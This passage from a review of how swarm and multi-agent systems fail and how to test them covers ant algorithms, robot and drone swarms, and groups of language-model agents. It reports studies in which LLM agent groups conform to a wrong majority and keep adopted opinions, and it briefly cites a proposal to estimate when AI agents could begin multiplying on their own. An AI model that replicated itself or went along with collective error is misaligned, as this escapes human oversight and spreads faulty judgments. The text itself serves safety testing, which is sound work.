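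No single group size is large enough for every test. Outcomes became completely predictable at two agents in one case and only at about 10,000 in another. Running 10,000 language models would be very expensive, so Flint and colleagues recorded how likely a model was to choose each word given each possible memory, then simulated large groups from these records. The results closely matched those of groups running the actual models. This shortcut works only if the possible memories are few enough to list, which rules out agents that hold open-ended conversations.

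A group's starting state also affects the opinion it settles on. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, 50 agents that began evenly divided on a question about gender always settled on the same side. When 90 per cent began on the other side, the group nearly always stayed there. In another test, the researchers added 35 agents with a fixed opinion and later removed them, but the group kept the opinion it had adopted. A tester who always starts with a balanced group would miss both effects.

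The same experiments suggest a first check that needs less computation than running whole groups. The researchers measured how one agent responds to majorities of different sizes and used this to predict which groups would stay stuck. The predictions held up well in simulations with nine models. Testers could use such measurements to decide which groups to run in full.

Other recent work mostly offers recommendations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) advises testing all the agents together, set up as users will run them, over many rounds of interaction, because some failures take time to develop. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) proposes estimating the population size at which agents could begin to multiply on their own. It also proposes repeating the estimate for each new generation of models, since more capable agents would reach that point in smaller groups.

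In practice, however, developers of such systems tend to write only one or two tests, for the main function, according to *FLARE* (2026). Better tools are appearing, but some still require much manual work. For example, the tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can disturb messages between agents, as well as the agents' calls to models and tools, but users have to compare the normal and disturbed runs themselves.

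### Which measures have been shown to work?

The evidence is strongest for measures against particular failures, though much of it comes from simulation.

| Failure | Design measure | Test that would expose the failure | Evidence for the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ants lock in to an early choice | Lower bound on pheromone | Many runs with different random starts | Proof that the ants eventually find a best solution, with no useful time limit |
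| Ants' average solution gets worse | Different pheromone representation | Plot of average quality per round | Simulations, with mixed results |
| Optimiser drifts to the centre | Steps that depend only on differences between positions | Shifted test problems | Unbiased results for particle swarms |
| Stuck robot anchors the swarm | Active fault detection | Motors disabled but signals left on, at several swarm sizes | Simulations with up to 60 robots |
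| Majority outvotes a good discovery | Limited communication range | A better option that appears late | Six out of six runs with 50 real robots |
| Robots jam | Fewer robots than the apparent optimum | Varied size and density, with every run plotted | Simulations of the jams; the safety margin is a recommendation |
| Drones react too late | Gentler corrections | Realistic delays added to the simulation | Outdoor flights with 30 drones |
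| Flock splits | A shared target | Model checking with at least three robots | Mathematical analysis |
| Design exploits its simulator | Ready-made behaviours | A second simulator, then real robots | Trials with 20 real robots |
| Language-model agents copy a mistake | Separate answers before discussion | Groups of several sizes that start with a wrong majority | Calculation for idealised agents |

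Fault injection and automated search have clearly found failures, but they reduce risk only if engineers then fix the design and test it again, as Jung and colleagues did.

Evidence for the broader processes is weaker. Failure mode and effect analysis correctly identified anchoring, but Winfield and Nembrini still concluded from it that swarms tolerate faults without being specially designed to. AERoS and the ten-question checklist are sensible recommendations, but neither paper compares swarms built with its method to swarms built without it. Researchers could make this comparison by giving several teams the same task, having only some of them follow the process, and counting the failures that an independent search finds in each design.
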